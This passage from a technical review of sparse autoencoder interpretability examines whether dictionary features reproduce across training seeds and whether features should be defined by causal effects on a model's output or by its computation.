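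Unstable entries in the main GPT-2 experiment tended to respond to spelling. One was active on words beginning with "Tor" and another on words beginning with "wr". Stable entries included one for "no longer" and similar negations and one for reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of descriptions of unstable entries and 11 percent of descriptions of stable entries, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the unstable group and 32 percent of the stable group. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88 percent accuracy on a test set of 100.

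The unstable entries also contributed less. Gerasimov's group set the coefficients of some entries to zero and inserted the resulting reconstruction into GPT-2. An unstable entry was active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44 percent, so the researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable one. Removing the stable entries still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because stable entries more often had very large coefficients. It also used random groups of entries from the two extremes of stability, so it doesn't show whether an individual entry's reproducibility predicts its causal importance.

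A control with a randomly initialized GPT-2 gives stronger support to the consistency view. Like Heap and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues got high description scores from a random network, but the share of stable entries fell sharply. Agreement between runs can therefore help distinguish a trained network from a random one when description scores are high for both.

### A fixed plane with movable axes

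An entry can fail to reappear even if every run finds the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run describes a plane with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses the same axes turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 3) is one unit of the first original axis plus three of the second, or 2.83 units of the first turned axis plus 1.41 of the second. Both descriptions are exact and use two entries. The runs find the same plane and can describe every activation in it, but they have no features in common.

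In a plane, the nearest turned axis still has a cosine of 0.71, which just passes the usual threshold. With more dimensions, the disagreement can be larger. In four dimensions, one run could use the ordinary axes and another could use

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5)

These four directions are at right angles to one another and span the same space as the ordinary axes, but none has a cosine above 0.5 with any of them. Someone who compared only single entries would conclude that the runs have nothing in common.

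Sparsity can determine which pair of axes is chosen. If most activations lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first pair is sparser because it needs one active entry for each of them, while the turned pair needs two. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, neither pair is sparser, so the choice depends on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable entries arise in this way. The unstable directions effectively spread over 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable ones spread over about 620. The main dimensions of the unstable entries in one run also accounted well for the unstable entries in other runs, so the region is reproducible even though the entries are not. But this region has hundreds of dimensions, not the two of a plane, and two regions that each cover about 60 percent of the dimensions would overlap considerably by chance.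 The results are therefore compatible with turned axes but do not prove that turned axes cause the instability.

An experiment on artificial data showed that the mechanism can work. The data had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane much better than chance would predict. This fits the uniqueness condition for sparse codes, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

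The data still contained the 20 features. The researchers took activations on which exactly one unstable entry was active and subtracted the contributions of all the stable entries. Each remainder was approximately one of the true directions in the plane. Clustering these remainders with k-means recovered many of the 20 directions much more accurately. This worked because the researchers knew how many directions there were and the other 80 features were already correct. Putting the recovered directions back into the dictionary and retraining the encoder did not improve the reconstruction.

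### Pooling runs

If only some features reappear across training runs, we can train several dictionaries and combine them. Gerasimov's group pooled the entries of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. A dictionary made from the entries least likely to reappear did worse than one trained for equally long from random directions.

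On SAEBench, the pooled dictionary scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on readability and on detecting known concepts with a single entry, but slightly lower on two tests that remove selected entries. The brief training made some of the pooled dictionary's entries less reproducible. So unstable directions seem to help with reconstruction, and keeping only stable ones works against the training objective.

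Another approach is to keep the features from every SAE. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) averages the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their seed. This is equivalent to putting all their entries in one large dictionary and dividing the coefficients by the number of SAEs. In a second version, boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones, which reduces duplication. On three language models, ensembles reconstructed activations better than a single SAE with the same number of entries, and different ensembles agreed more with each other than single SAEs did.

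Pooling would increase agreement even if no single run became more reliable. Suppose a feature has a 25 percent chance of appearing in any one run. The chance that at least one of eight runs contains it is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90 percent, so two pools of eight will usually both have it. Pooling is useful to someone who wants to miss as few features as possible. But if the reason to trust a feature is that it reappears in independent runs, a pool that keeps every feature includes many that don't meet that standard.

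### Ordering the entries and solving for the codes

Other remedies change the training so that fewer solutions are equally good. The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues gives each dictionary entry a fixed rank, and it recovered known features much better than an ordinary SAE. Its loss is a weighted sum of reconstruction errors, where the first uses only the first entry, the second uses the first two, and so on up to the whole dictionary. An entry near the front has to be useful without the later ones, so the most useful features should move to the front in every run. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution has the true features in order of frequency, provided that the uniqueness condition for sparse codes holds and no two features are equally frequent.

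The results on language models are mixed. The researchers compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same idea to a few nested groups instead of to every entry. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAEs agreed better on the order of the entries. Their first thousand or so entries were more reproducible than those of the Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen groups, but their later entries were less reproducible, as was the dictionary on average. On Pythia-70M, only about the first 128 entries were more reproducible than that Matryoshka SAE's.

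Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the problem to the one-pass encoder. Their method removes the encoder and solves for each activation's coefficients separately, taking many small steps to reduce the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. It then recalculates the selected coefficients without the penalty, which had shrunk them, and updates the dictionary. Another penalty keeps dictionary entries that are active together from becoming too similar. Across image and language models, agreement between dictionaries was 17.6 percent higher than the average of six other SAE designs, and agreement between coefficients was 35.9 percent higher.

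### Archetypal dictionaries and their starting point

The most striking improvement came from tying the dictionary to the data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every direction to be a weighted average of typical activations. If each row of D is one direction, the dictionary is

D = WC

The rows of C are k-means centres of the activations (32,000 in the main experiments) and stay fixed during training. The weights in W cannot be negative and sum to one for each direction, so a direction cannot point where there are no data. A relaxed version adds a small learned correction to each direction. On the image model DINOv2, the paired entries of different runs had an average cosine of 0.93 with the relaxed version and 0.54 with TopK, while both explained about 89 percent of the variance.

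Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this agreement comes mostly from the starting point. In the published implementation, each direction starts at one of the k-means centres, and all runs use the same centres. Two runs therefore start with identical dictionaries and differ only in the encoder's starting values and the order of the data. Paulo and Belrose, like Song's group, kept the data order fixed and varied the starting dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starting points move towards the same solution. Only stabilization suggests that the data determine the features.

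A test for stabilization on Pythia-160M started archetypal SAEs from random dictionaries. The distance between runs was measured as one minus the cosine similarity between a dictionary entry and the nearest entry in the other run. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average distance had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35 between archetypal runs, while between ordinary TopK runs it had fallen to 0.17.

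In another experiment, they initialized an ordinary TopK SAE with the k-means centres, without the archetypal constraint. The table shows distances between pairs matched by the Hungarian algorithm, and lower values mean more agreement.

| SAE and starting point | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Variance explained, Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 57% | 94% |
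| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 54% | 76% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 57% | 91% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed most, so the constraint was not needed for the agreement and even reduced it. Any method can be made reproducible in this sense by having everyone use the same published seed and data order, but getting the same dictionary would not make its features more accurate.

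The second criticism is that cosine similarity makes everything look similar if all activations are far from zero in roughly the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if we subtract their average, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. For the k-means centres in these experiments, the average cosine between different centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and almost exactly zero after subtracting the mean. Fel and colleagues report that they standardized their activations, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

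Fel's group do not appear to have published a reply. The criticism covers only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings. It also does not affect two of the original results, because they do not compare runs. With dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for the image model ConvNeXt, the closest entries to the directions the model uses to recognize its classes had an average cosine of up to 0.56 with the archetypal method, against 0.17 with TopK. On collages of known objects, single archetypal entries detected the objects with about 95 percent accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81 percent for TopK and 77 percent for k-means alone. Archetypal dictionaries may therefore have advantages on image models, even though their reproducibility is poor evidence for those advantages. On text, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get the method to reconstruct competitively.

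### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help to recognize stable features from one run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues showed that this is largely possible for TopK SAEs. They ran training three times on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then tried to predict these labels from six simple statistics of one run.

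The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between an entry and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable entry at random, crowding ranked the stable one higher 81.6 percent of the time. Activation frequency did so 61.0 percent of the time, and all six statistics together did so 86.9 percent of the time. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, after which it reached 77 percent.

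Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, that every run would find an isolated direction but different runs could choose different axes in a crowded region. They therefore checked whether entries in crowded regions only seem stable because some nearby entry always passes the threshold. Matched entries were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest entry in the other run had almost no correlation. Matches were best in the most crowded regions, so matched entries usually represented the same feature.

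This does not necessarily contradict the account of shared regions. Hundreds of unstable directions can lie within the same 450 dimensions and still be nearly at right angles to one another, so none of them has to be crowded. Lim's group suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with several entries. The training method may also tend to split one concept into several similar entries, which would explain why they reappear. All three runs also used the same data order, which probably made them agree more.

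### Agreement on the wrong features

The main objection to the consistency view is that runs can agree because they share the same errors. Changing the seed leaves the loss, the sparsity rule and the texts unchanged, and any of these can push every run towards the same wrong features. For example, principal component analysis returns the same directions every time, apart from sign, as long as their variances differ, but few researchers would conclude that these directions are the features a network uses.

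On Wang and colleagues' artificial data, ordinary SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true features. Agreement between runs therefore isn't a reliable lower bound on correctness, although it was one in Song and colleagues' experiments.

The number of active entries raises the same problem. In the GPT-2 experiments, reducing it from 80 to 32 increased the share of stable entries from 50 to 62 percent. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with too few active entries mix features, and that many published SAEs probably have too few. If this applies to the GPT-2 SAEs, choosing the most reproducible setting would favour features that are more mixed.

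Choi and colleagues provide the best evidence for keeping reproducible features. They compared seven methods on 16 kinds of artificial data and found that methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true dictionaries and coefficients better, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.99 respectively. However, the true features in their data pointed in random directions and occurred independently. Such data are unlikely to cause the systematic errors that occur when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". In that case, every run could absorb the same words into the same dictionary entries, and the runs would agree perfectly despite the error.

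Defenders of consistency can accept this and treat reproducibility as only a necessary condition, but even that is too strict for single features found by current methods. The 20 directions in the artificial plane were real, yet most runs missed them. Paulo and Belrose found the entry for Supreme Court citations in only one of two runs, though its description was clear and accurate. A missing match is therefore a reason for caution, especially with rare features, but it does not show that a feature is spurious.

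Reappearing with a different sparsity rule, dictionary size or set of texts is a harder test for a feature, because the runs share fewer sources of error. But all these comparisons use only the features' directions and the texts on which they are active. Two matched features could still affect the network's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effects on the output.

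## The view that features are what changes the model's behaviour

On the causal view, a difference between two activations matters only if replacing one with the other changes what the model does. Researchers should therefore group activations by their effects and keep the dictionary entries that change the model's behaviour when altered. Similarity, sparsity and agreement between runs don't measure what later layers do with an activation.

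### Grouping by prediction and grouping by effect

The most exact version of this idea comes from research on images. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, asked which features of an image cause a behaviour, such as a person's answer to a question or the firing of a neuron. Let x be the image and T the behaviour, which either occurs or doesn't. They define two partitions of the set of images:

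- The observational partition puts two images together if P(T | x) is the same for both. This is how often the behaviour occurs when the image turns up by itself.
- The causal partition puts two images together if P(T | do(x)) is the same for both. Here do(x) means that an experimenter puts the image in place and changes nothing else.

A barometer shows the difference. Its reading predicts the weather, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather.

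In the main example, a hidden coin decides whether the image contains a vertical bar. The same coin also makes the behaviour more likely, but not through the image. A separate coin decides whether there is a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar makes the behaviour more likely. The table shows how often the behaviour occurs.

| Bars in the image | When the image turns up by itself | When an experimenter inserts it |
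| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 17% |
| Vertical only | 33% | 17% |
| Horizontal only | 67% | 83% |
| Both | 100% | 83% |

The observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has two. The vertical bar is a good predictor of the behaviour because it indicates how the first coin landed, but drawing one on the image does not change that result. When an experimenter inserts an image without a horizontal bar, the coin still lands each way half the time, so the behaviour occurs in 17 percent of cases, the average of 0 and 33 percent.

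### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

The causal partition in this example merges observational classes but never splits one. Chalupka and colleagues prove that this holds for almost all the probability distributions that produce a given observational partition. The exceptions have measure zero, so a distribution picked at random would have no chance of being one.

An exception occurs only when a hidden common cause exactly cancels a difference in effect. Suppose a hidden factor is present half the time. With image A, the behaviour has a probability of 0.2 when the factor is absent and 0.6 when it is present. With image B, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8. Inserting A therefore produces the behaviour with probability 0.4, and inserting B with probability 0.6. But if the factor is present in 75 percent of the natural appearances of A and 25 percent of those of B, the behaviour follows each image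 exactly half the time. The two images then share an observational class despite their different effects. If we change any one of these numbers slightly, the images fall into different observational classes, as the theorem leads us to expect.

The theorem assumes that the variables take discrete values, that the behaviour comes after the image, and that the image does not depict it. Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, adds a technical condition on the hidden common causes. Nobody picks brains or trained networks at random, so a training process could in principle produce exact cancellations more often than the theorem suggests. With limited data, near-cancellations are as harmful as exact ones, because we cannot tell a probability of 0.500 from one of 0.501.

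If the theorem applies, we need only a few experiments. We estimate P(T | x) from ordinary data, sort the images into observational classes, insert one image from each class, and merge the classes whose images have the same effect. In the bars example, four experiments, each repeated often enough to estimate a probability, would determine the effect of every possible image.

Chalupka and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data of this kind. They trained a small neural network on the causal labels and used it to alter images so that the behaviour would switch on or off. Almost 40 percent of the first alterations failed. After 20 rounds of adding the altered images and their true effects to the training data, about 6 percent failed. The network had learned to add and remove horizontal bars and to leave the vertical ones alone.

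### What breaks the tie between colour and shape

K-means could not choose between colour and shape for the four coloured objects, whose activations were (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose we now insert each activation and record the output of a later layer. The causal partition depends on what that layer computes:

| Output of the later layer | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Causal classes |
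| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour number | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2, by colour |
| Sum of both numbers | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Product of both numbers | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2, by diagonal |
| Twice colour plus shape | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 4 |

If the layer uses only the colour number, the splits are no longer tied. The answer also no longer depends on the scale of the colour number or the frequency of each colour, either of which could determine which split k-means finds.

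A layer that adds the two numbers puts the red circle and the blue square in the same class, even though these activations are 2.83 apart and each is closer to the red square. A layer that multiplies the numbers produces the diagonal split, which has the worst k-means score. The distance between activations can therefore be a very poor predictor of their effects.

The last row shows a weakness of partitions. All four effects differ, so every object has its own class, and the partition does not record that colour and shape make separate contributions of different sizes. The same problem arises with French legal text. Suppose French alone increases some output by 1 and legal language alone increases it by 2. The combination might increase it by 3, if the layer adds the two responses, or by 7, if the layer has a special response to French legal text. Both cases have three causal classes, so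 we can only tell the cases apart by comparing the sizes of the effects. This is a reason to apply the causal criterion to dictionary entries as well as to groups.

### Where observation misleads inside a network

In a language model, x can be an activation and T a property of the output, such as whether the next word is French. If x is the complete state of one layer, with the activations at all positions, the remaining layers compute the output from x alone, whether the network produced x from a text or an experimenter inserted it. P(T | x) therefore equals P(T | do(x)), and the observational and causal partitions are identical.

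However, researchers usually change the activation at only one position. The earlier text also shaped the activations at the other positions, so they can act like the hidden coin. Suppose half of our texts are French, and the activations at positions A and B both mark the language, but the later layers use only the marker at B. In unaltered texts, the marker at A predicts the language of the next word perfectly. But if we set the marker at A, the next word is still French in half the texts, whichever value we choose, so there are two observational classes at A but only one causal class.

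The later layers might also use both markers. Suppose the probability of a French word is 0.1, plus 0.3 if there is a marker at A and 0.5 if there is one at B. Ordinary texts have both markers or neither, so the marker at A seems to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. But if half of texts have the markers, adding the one at A instead of removing it, while leaving B unchanged, raises the average probability only from 0.35 to 0.65. Any run of an SAE trained on position A could find the marker in either example, because the activations at A are the same in both.

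Setting the marker at A in an English text also creates a combination that never occurs naturally, and the network's response to it may be misleading.

P(T | do(x)) is an average over the texts into which we insert x, so the causal partition also depends to some extent on the choice of texts. Suppose an activation makes a semicolon 20 percentage points more likely in computer code and 20 points less likely in prose. If the texts are half code and half prose, its average effect is zero, so it is grouped with activations that do nothing. If there is more code than prose, its average effect is positive and it is no longer in that group. We could require two activations to have the same effect in every text, but far fewer activations would then count as equivalent.

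### Measuring the effects of dictionary entries

Intervening separately on every entry of a large dictionary takes a long time, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a faster approximation. They choose a measure m of the output and define the effect of an entry as the change in m when they replace the entry's coefficient with its value on another text. For example, the texts might be "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The gradient of m gives the rate at which m changes with each coefficient. Multiplying this rate by the change in the coefficient estimates the effect. Estimating the effects of all entries takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

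Marks and colleagues kept only the entries whose average effect exceeded a threshold. About 100 such units explained most of Pythia-70M's performance at choosing between singular and plural verbs, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. This comparison favours the dictionaries because the units included whole reconstruction errors, each a vector of many numbers, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

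They also tested whether the selected entries were useful by training a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right 62 percent of the time, and its answers matched gender 87 percent of the time. The researchers found 67 entries with a large effect on the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent, and the match with gender fell to 54 percent, close to chance. Ablating random entries changed almost nothing. Measuring effects narrowed the dictionary to a few dozen entries, but a person still had to decide what those entries meant, because gender predicted the label as well as profession did in the training data.

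A dictionary entry's effect can differ a good deal from what you would expect from its activity. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives entries an input score and an output score. Both use the 20 tokens that an entry's direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output step. The input score is the share of the entry's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers strongly amplify the entry after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how probable the best-ranked token from the list becomes.

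They scored 100 random entries from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few entries scored high on both. One entry in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing after "primary". An entry for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

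Arad and colleagues then used the output score to select entries for AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text on whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives the combined ratings for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE entries, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE entries, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
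| SAE entries with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's original figures, but compared with their own repetition of AxBench, selection multiplied the rating by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose entries scored too low, which would raise the SAE's average. Still, filtering out random entries in a related experiment brought no significant improvement, so the output score picks out entries that are better for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing the entries whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

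The output score only measures how much an entry makes particular tokens more likely straight away. Entries in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, but they may still matter a great deal, for example by passing the subject of a sentence to a later layer that determines the verb. So although a low output score is a good reason not to steer with an entry, it is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

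### Training dictionaries to preserve the output

Selection cannot help if the dictionary lacks the important features in the first place. An SAE's usual loss treats all reconstruction errors of the same size alike, even if one ruins the output and another has no effect. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the rest of the network run, and minimize

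KL(ŷ, y) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here y is the network's original set of probabilities for the next token, and ŷ is the set it produces from the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets differ and is zero when they are the same. The network's own parameters stay fixed. The end-to-end SAE's reconstruction no longer has to resemble the original activation. A second version adds to the loss the squared difference between the original and altered activations at every later layer, so that the network should also reach its output in a similar way.

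Braun and colleagues trained all three types of dictionary on one layer of GPT-2, starting with 46,080 entries each. The table compares dictionaries that preserve GPT-2's predictions about equally well. The last column shows how much each one raises GPT-2's prediction loss above its normal value of 3.139.

| What training preserves | Active entries per activation | Entries in use | Increase in loss |
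| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The activation (ordinary SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed at least about twice as many active entries for the same result, and neither a larger dictionary nor more training data noticeably closed the gap. Much of what the ordinary SAE represents therefore makes little difference to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of the entries were at least as accurate for the version that preserves later activations as for the ordinary SAE, but training took two to three and a half times as long.

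However, the SAEs trained only on the output were much less consistent than the other two types, and learned quite different features from different seeds. Their reconstructions also led to very different activations in later layers, even though the final probabilities were similar. The coloured shapes suggest why. If the later layers use only the colour number, a dictionary can rebuild the red square as (1, 1), (1, 0) or (1, −7) without changing the output. Its entry for red can point along (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8), since a larger coefficient makes up for the smaller colour number. So the output determines which activations are interchangeable, but not which directions a dictionary should contain. Adding the later activations to the loss removes some of this freedom, but the features are then no longer chosen only for their effect on the output.

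Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the ordinary reconstruction loss and change the way TopK selects its entries. They first showed that the size of a random change to an activation in GPT-2 is only weakly related to its effect on the prediction loss. The effect of a given change could vary by as much as a factor of 1,000 with its direction. The gradient predicted the effect much better, particularly for small changes and in later layers. Their gradient SAE therefore keeps the k entries with the highest values of

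zᵢ(1 + β|gᵢ|)

where gᵢ is the rate at which the prediction loss changes along entry i's direction, and β is 100,000. Suppose one entry has a coefficient of 3 and a gradient of 0.00001, and another has a coefficient of 1 and a gradient of 0.0001. Ordinary TopK prefers the one with the coefficient of 3. The gradient version gives it a value of 6 and the other a value of 11, so the smaller but more influential entry wins.

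On a layer of GPT-2, with 32 active entries, 34 percent of the gradient SAE's entries were inactive over a run of test batches, compared with 43 percent for TopK. Steering with the gradient SAE's entries raised the probability of the tokens their directions point towards by, on average, more than five times as much as steering with TopK's. The strongest entries of the two SAEs were about equally strong, and the gain came mainly from fewer entries with no effect. Three human raters found the two dictionaries about equally easy to interpret.

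One drawback is that the prediction loss depends on which token comes next in the text. The same activation can therefore get different active entries when different words follow it, although the network has no access to those words. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If the output is flat near an activation and changes sharply farther away, the method will underrate the direction that leads there.

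### Grouping answers by meaning and mechanism

Effects can also guide the grouping of a model's answers. Two answers with the same meaning may depend on different features of the prompt, and answers with different meanings may depend on the same ones. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, describe each answer with two vectors. One represents its meaning, and comes from a separate model. The other lists how much each feature in the prompt contributed to the answer's words, which they estimate from gradients as Marks and colleagues do. The features come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input. The method then minimizes

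H + β(γE + (1 − γ)A)

where H is the number of bits (up to a constant) needed to record which cluster an answer belongs to, E is the average spread of meanings within the clusters, and A is the average spread of contributions. The setting β controls how fine the clusters are, and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much meaning counts relative to mechanism.

For one question about who sang a song, the researchers sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. At β = 0.5, the method found three clusters, which differed mainly in style, such as whether the answer named a solo singer or described a band. Each cluster contained many different invented artists. The method found five clusters at β = 0.75 and nine at β = 1.0, partly because larger clusters had split.

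On 300 ambiguous questions with 500 answers each, the method had a lower combined spread than k-means in 94 percent of the settings tested. I give this figure little weight because most of the difference seems to come from how each method calculates its centres. The new method uses medians, which minimize this particular measure of spread, while k-means uses averages. At one setting, the new method almost always left all answers in a single cluster and had a contribution spread of 19, while k-means produced several clusters and had a spread of 45. Splitting answers into more groups cannot make them less alike, so the choice of centres probably explains the higher spread for k-means.

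The interventions are better evidence. For each cluster, Cho and colleagues took the 5 or 10 features that contributed most to a typical answer, turned them up or down in the prompt, and measured whether answers in that cluster became more likely. The correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was between 0.20 and 0.39, depending on the settings. It was between 0.10 and 0.23 when they took the features from a random answer in the same cluster, and close to zero when they clustered by meaning alone. Clusters that take mechanism into account therefore give some information about causes, although the correlations are modest. Cho and colleagues note that successful steering does not rule out that other features would also work.

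### When every activation has its own effect

Chalupka and colleagues restrict their theory to discrete outcomes and leave continuous ones for later work. A language model outputs discrete tokens, but the probability of each token varies continuously with the activation. Almost any change to an activation slightly shifts at least one of these probabilities. Under the strict definition, nearly every activation is therefore in its own causal class, which makes the causal partition as uninformative as a dictionary with one entry per activation.

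Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, raise this problem for the method in general and consider two remedies. One is to divide the outcome into intervals. If the outcome is the probability that the model assigns to a French word, we could use one interval below 0.5 and one above. But this would separate activations that lead to 0.49 and 0.51 while grouping together those that lead to 0.51 and 0.99. If the outcome is random, intervals may not help at all, because each activation can still give a slightly different probability of the outcome falling in each interval.

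The other remedy is to treat effects as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, an effect of 0.50 matches 0.54, and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58. This rule therefore does not divide activations into groups by itself, and we have to cluster the effects. Huang and colleagues argue that approximate partitions always exist if we only require any sizeable part of a group to have about the same average effect as the whole group. Since such partitions would exist for any network, their existence does not show that a particular network's activations fall into natural groups.

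Clustering effects has the same problems as clustering activations. We still need a distance and a rule for the number of groups, and Kleinberg's theorem applies whatever the distances measure. But distances between effects are less arbitrary than distances between activations, because they do not change when we rescale an activation and adjust the next layer's weights to match. The effects may also have clearer gaps between them. If inserting any red activation gives a probability near 0.9 and inserting any blue one gives a probability near 0.1, every reasonable tolerance leads to the same two groups. Experiments can test whether real networks have such gaps.

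The choice of outcome is harder to avoid, because whether something counts as a cause depends on it. A barometer needle has no effect on the weather, but it does affect whether people pack an umbrella. Marks and colleagues found features for singular and plural because they compared "is" with "are". They might have missed those features if they had measured only whether the next word was a verb. Eberhardt deliberately merges outcomes to obtain coarser causes, and *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) ties the right level of detail to an agent's goals. Even if we used the probabilities of all possible next tokens, we would still have to decide how far ahead to look, because a feature that prepares a rhyme might affect only a word several tokens later.

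So the causal view moves part of the choice from the activations to the outcome, the tolerance and the texts. But once we have made those choices, experiments can show that a grouping is wrong. Eberhardt's example is total cholesterol, which combines one type that raises the risk of heart disease with another that lowers it. The effect of raising the total depends on which type we add, so the total is too coarse to count as a cause. Similarly, if a network's later layers don't use shape, no choice of outcome or tolerance will separate squares from circles. If they use both colour and shape, the outcome we choose can determine whether we split by colour or by shape.

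## The view that features must be read from the model's computation

Intervention experiments treat the later layers as a black box. Defenders of the computational view think researchers should also use the weights of those layers, which fully determine what the layers compute. A method that uses only the activations of one layer, such as an SAE, finds features of the activations, meaning the parts that describe the activations most briefly. Defenders of the computational view want features of the model, meaning the parts that make the whole computation simplest to describe. If we draw every feature as a point and link it to the later features it helps to compute, the features of the model are the ones that give the fewest links, with separate modules for separate tasks.

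### What activations alone can hide

Activations can contain patterns that the network never uses. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and the points (x, y) always lie on a complicated curve, but the network computes its output as if the numbers were unrelated. The activations will also lie on a curve, and a method that decomposes them will find that curve even though the network doesn't use it. Real text reflects more relationships in the world than a network of limited size can learn to use, so understanding a network's activations completely could be harder than understanding the network.

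Even if the network uses a pattern, it may divide that pattern differently from the dictionary. Suppose the pattern is a curve that winds through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 entries may cover it with 500 short segments, while the later layers use 100 directions, which are coarser along most of the curve and finer on a few stretches that matter for the output. The activations don't show which stretches those are. Similarly, an SAE may return an entry for "red square" when the later layers use colour and shape separately.

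Other directions are by-products of the way a network approximates a function. Suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds the first to twice the second and twice the third. For whole numbers from 0 to 3, the result is x²:

| x | Activation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

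The next layer's output depends only on the activation's component along (1, 2, 2), so adding any multiple of (2, −1, 0) to the activation leaves the output unchanged. But the first neuron varies most, and the next layer gives it the least weight. Principal component analysis of these four activations returns roughly (0.78, 0.57, 0.26) as the main direction.

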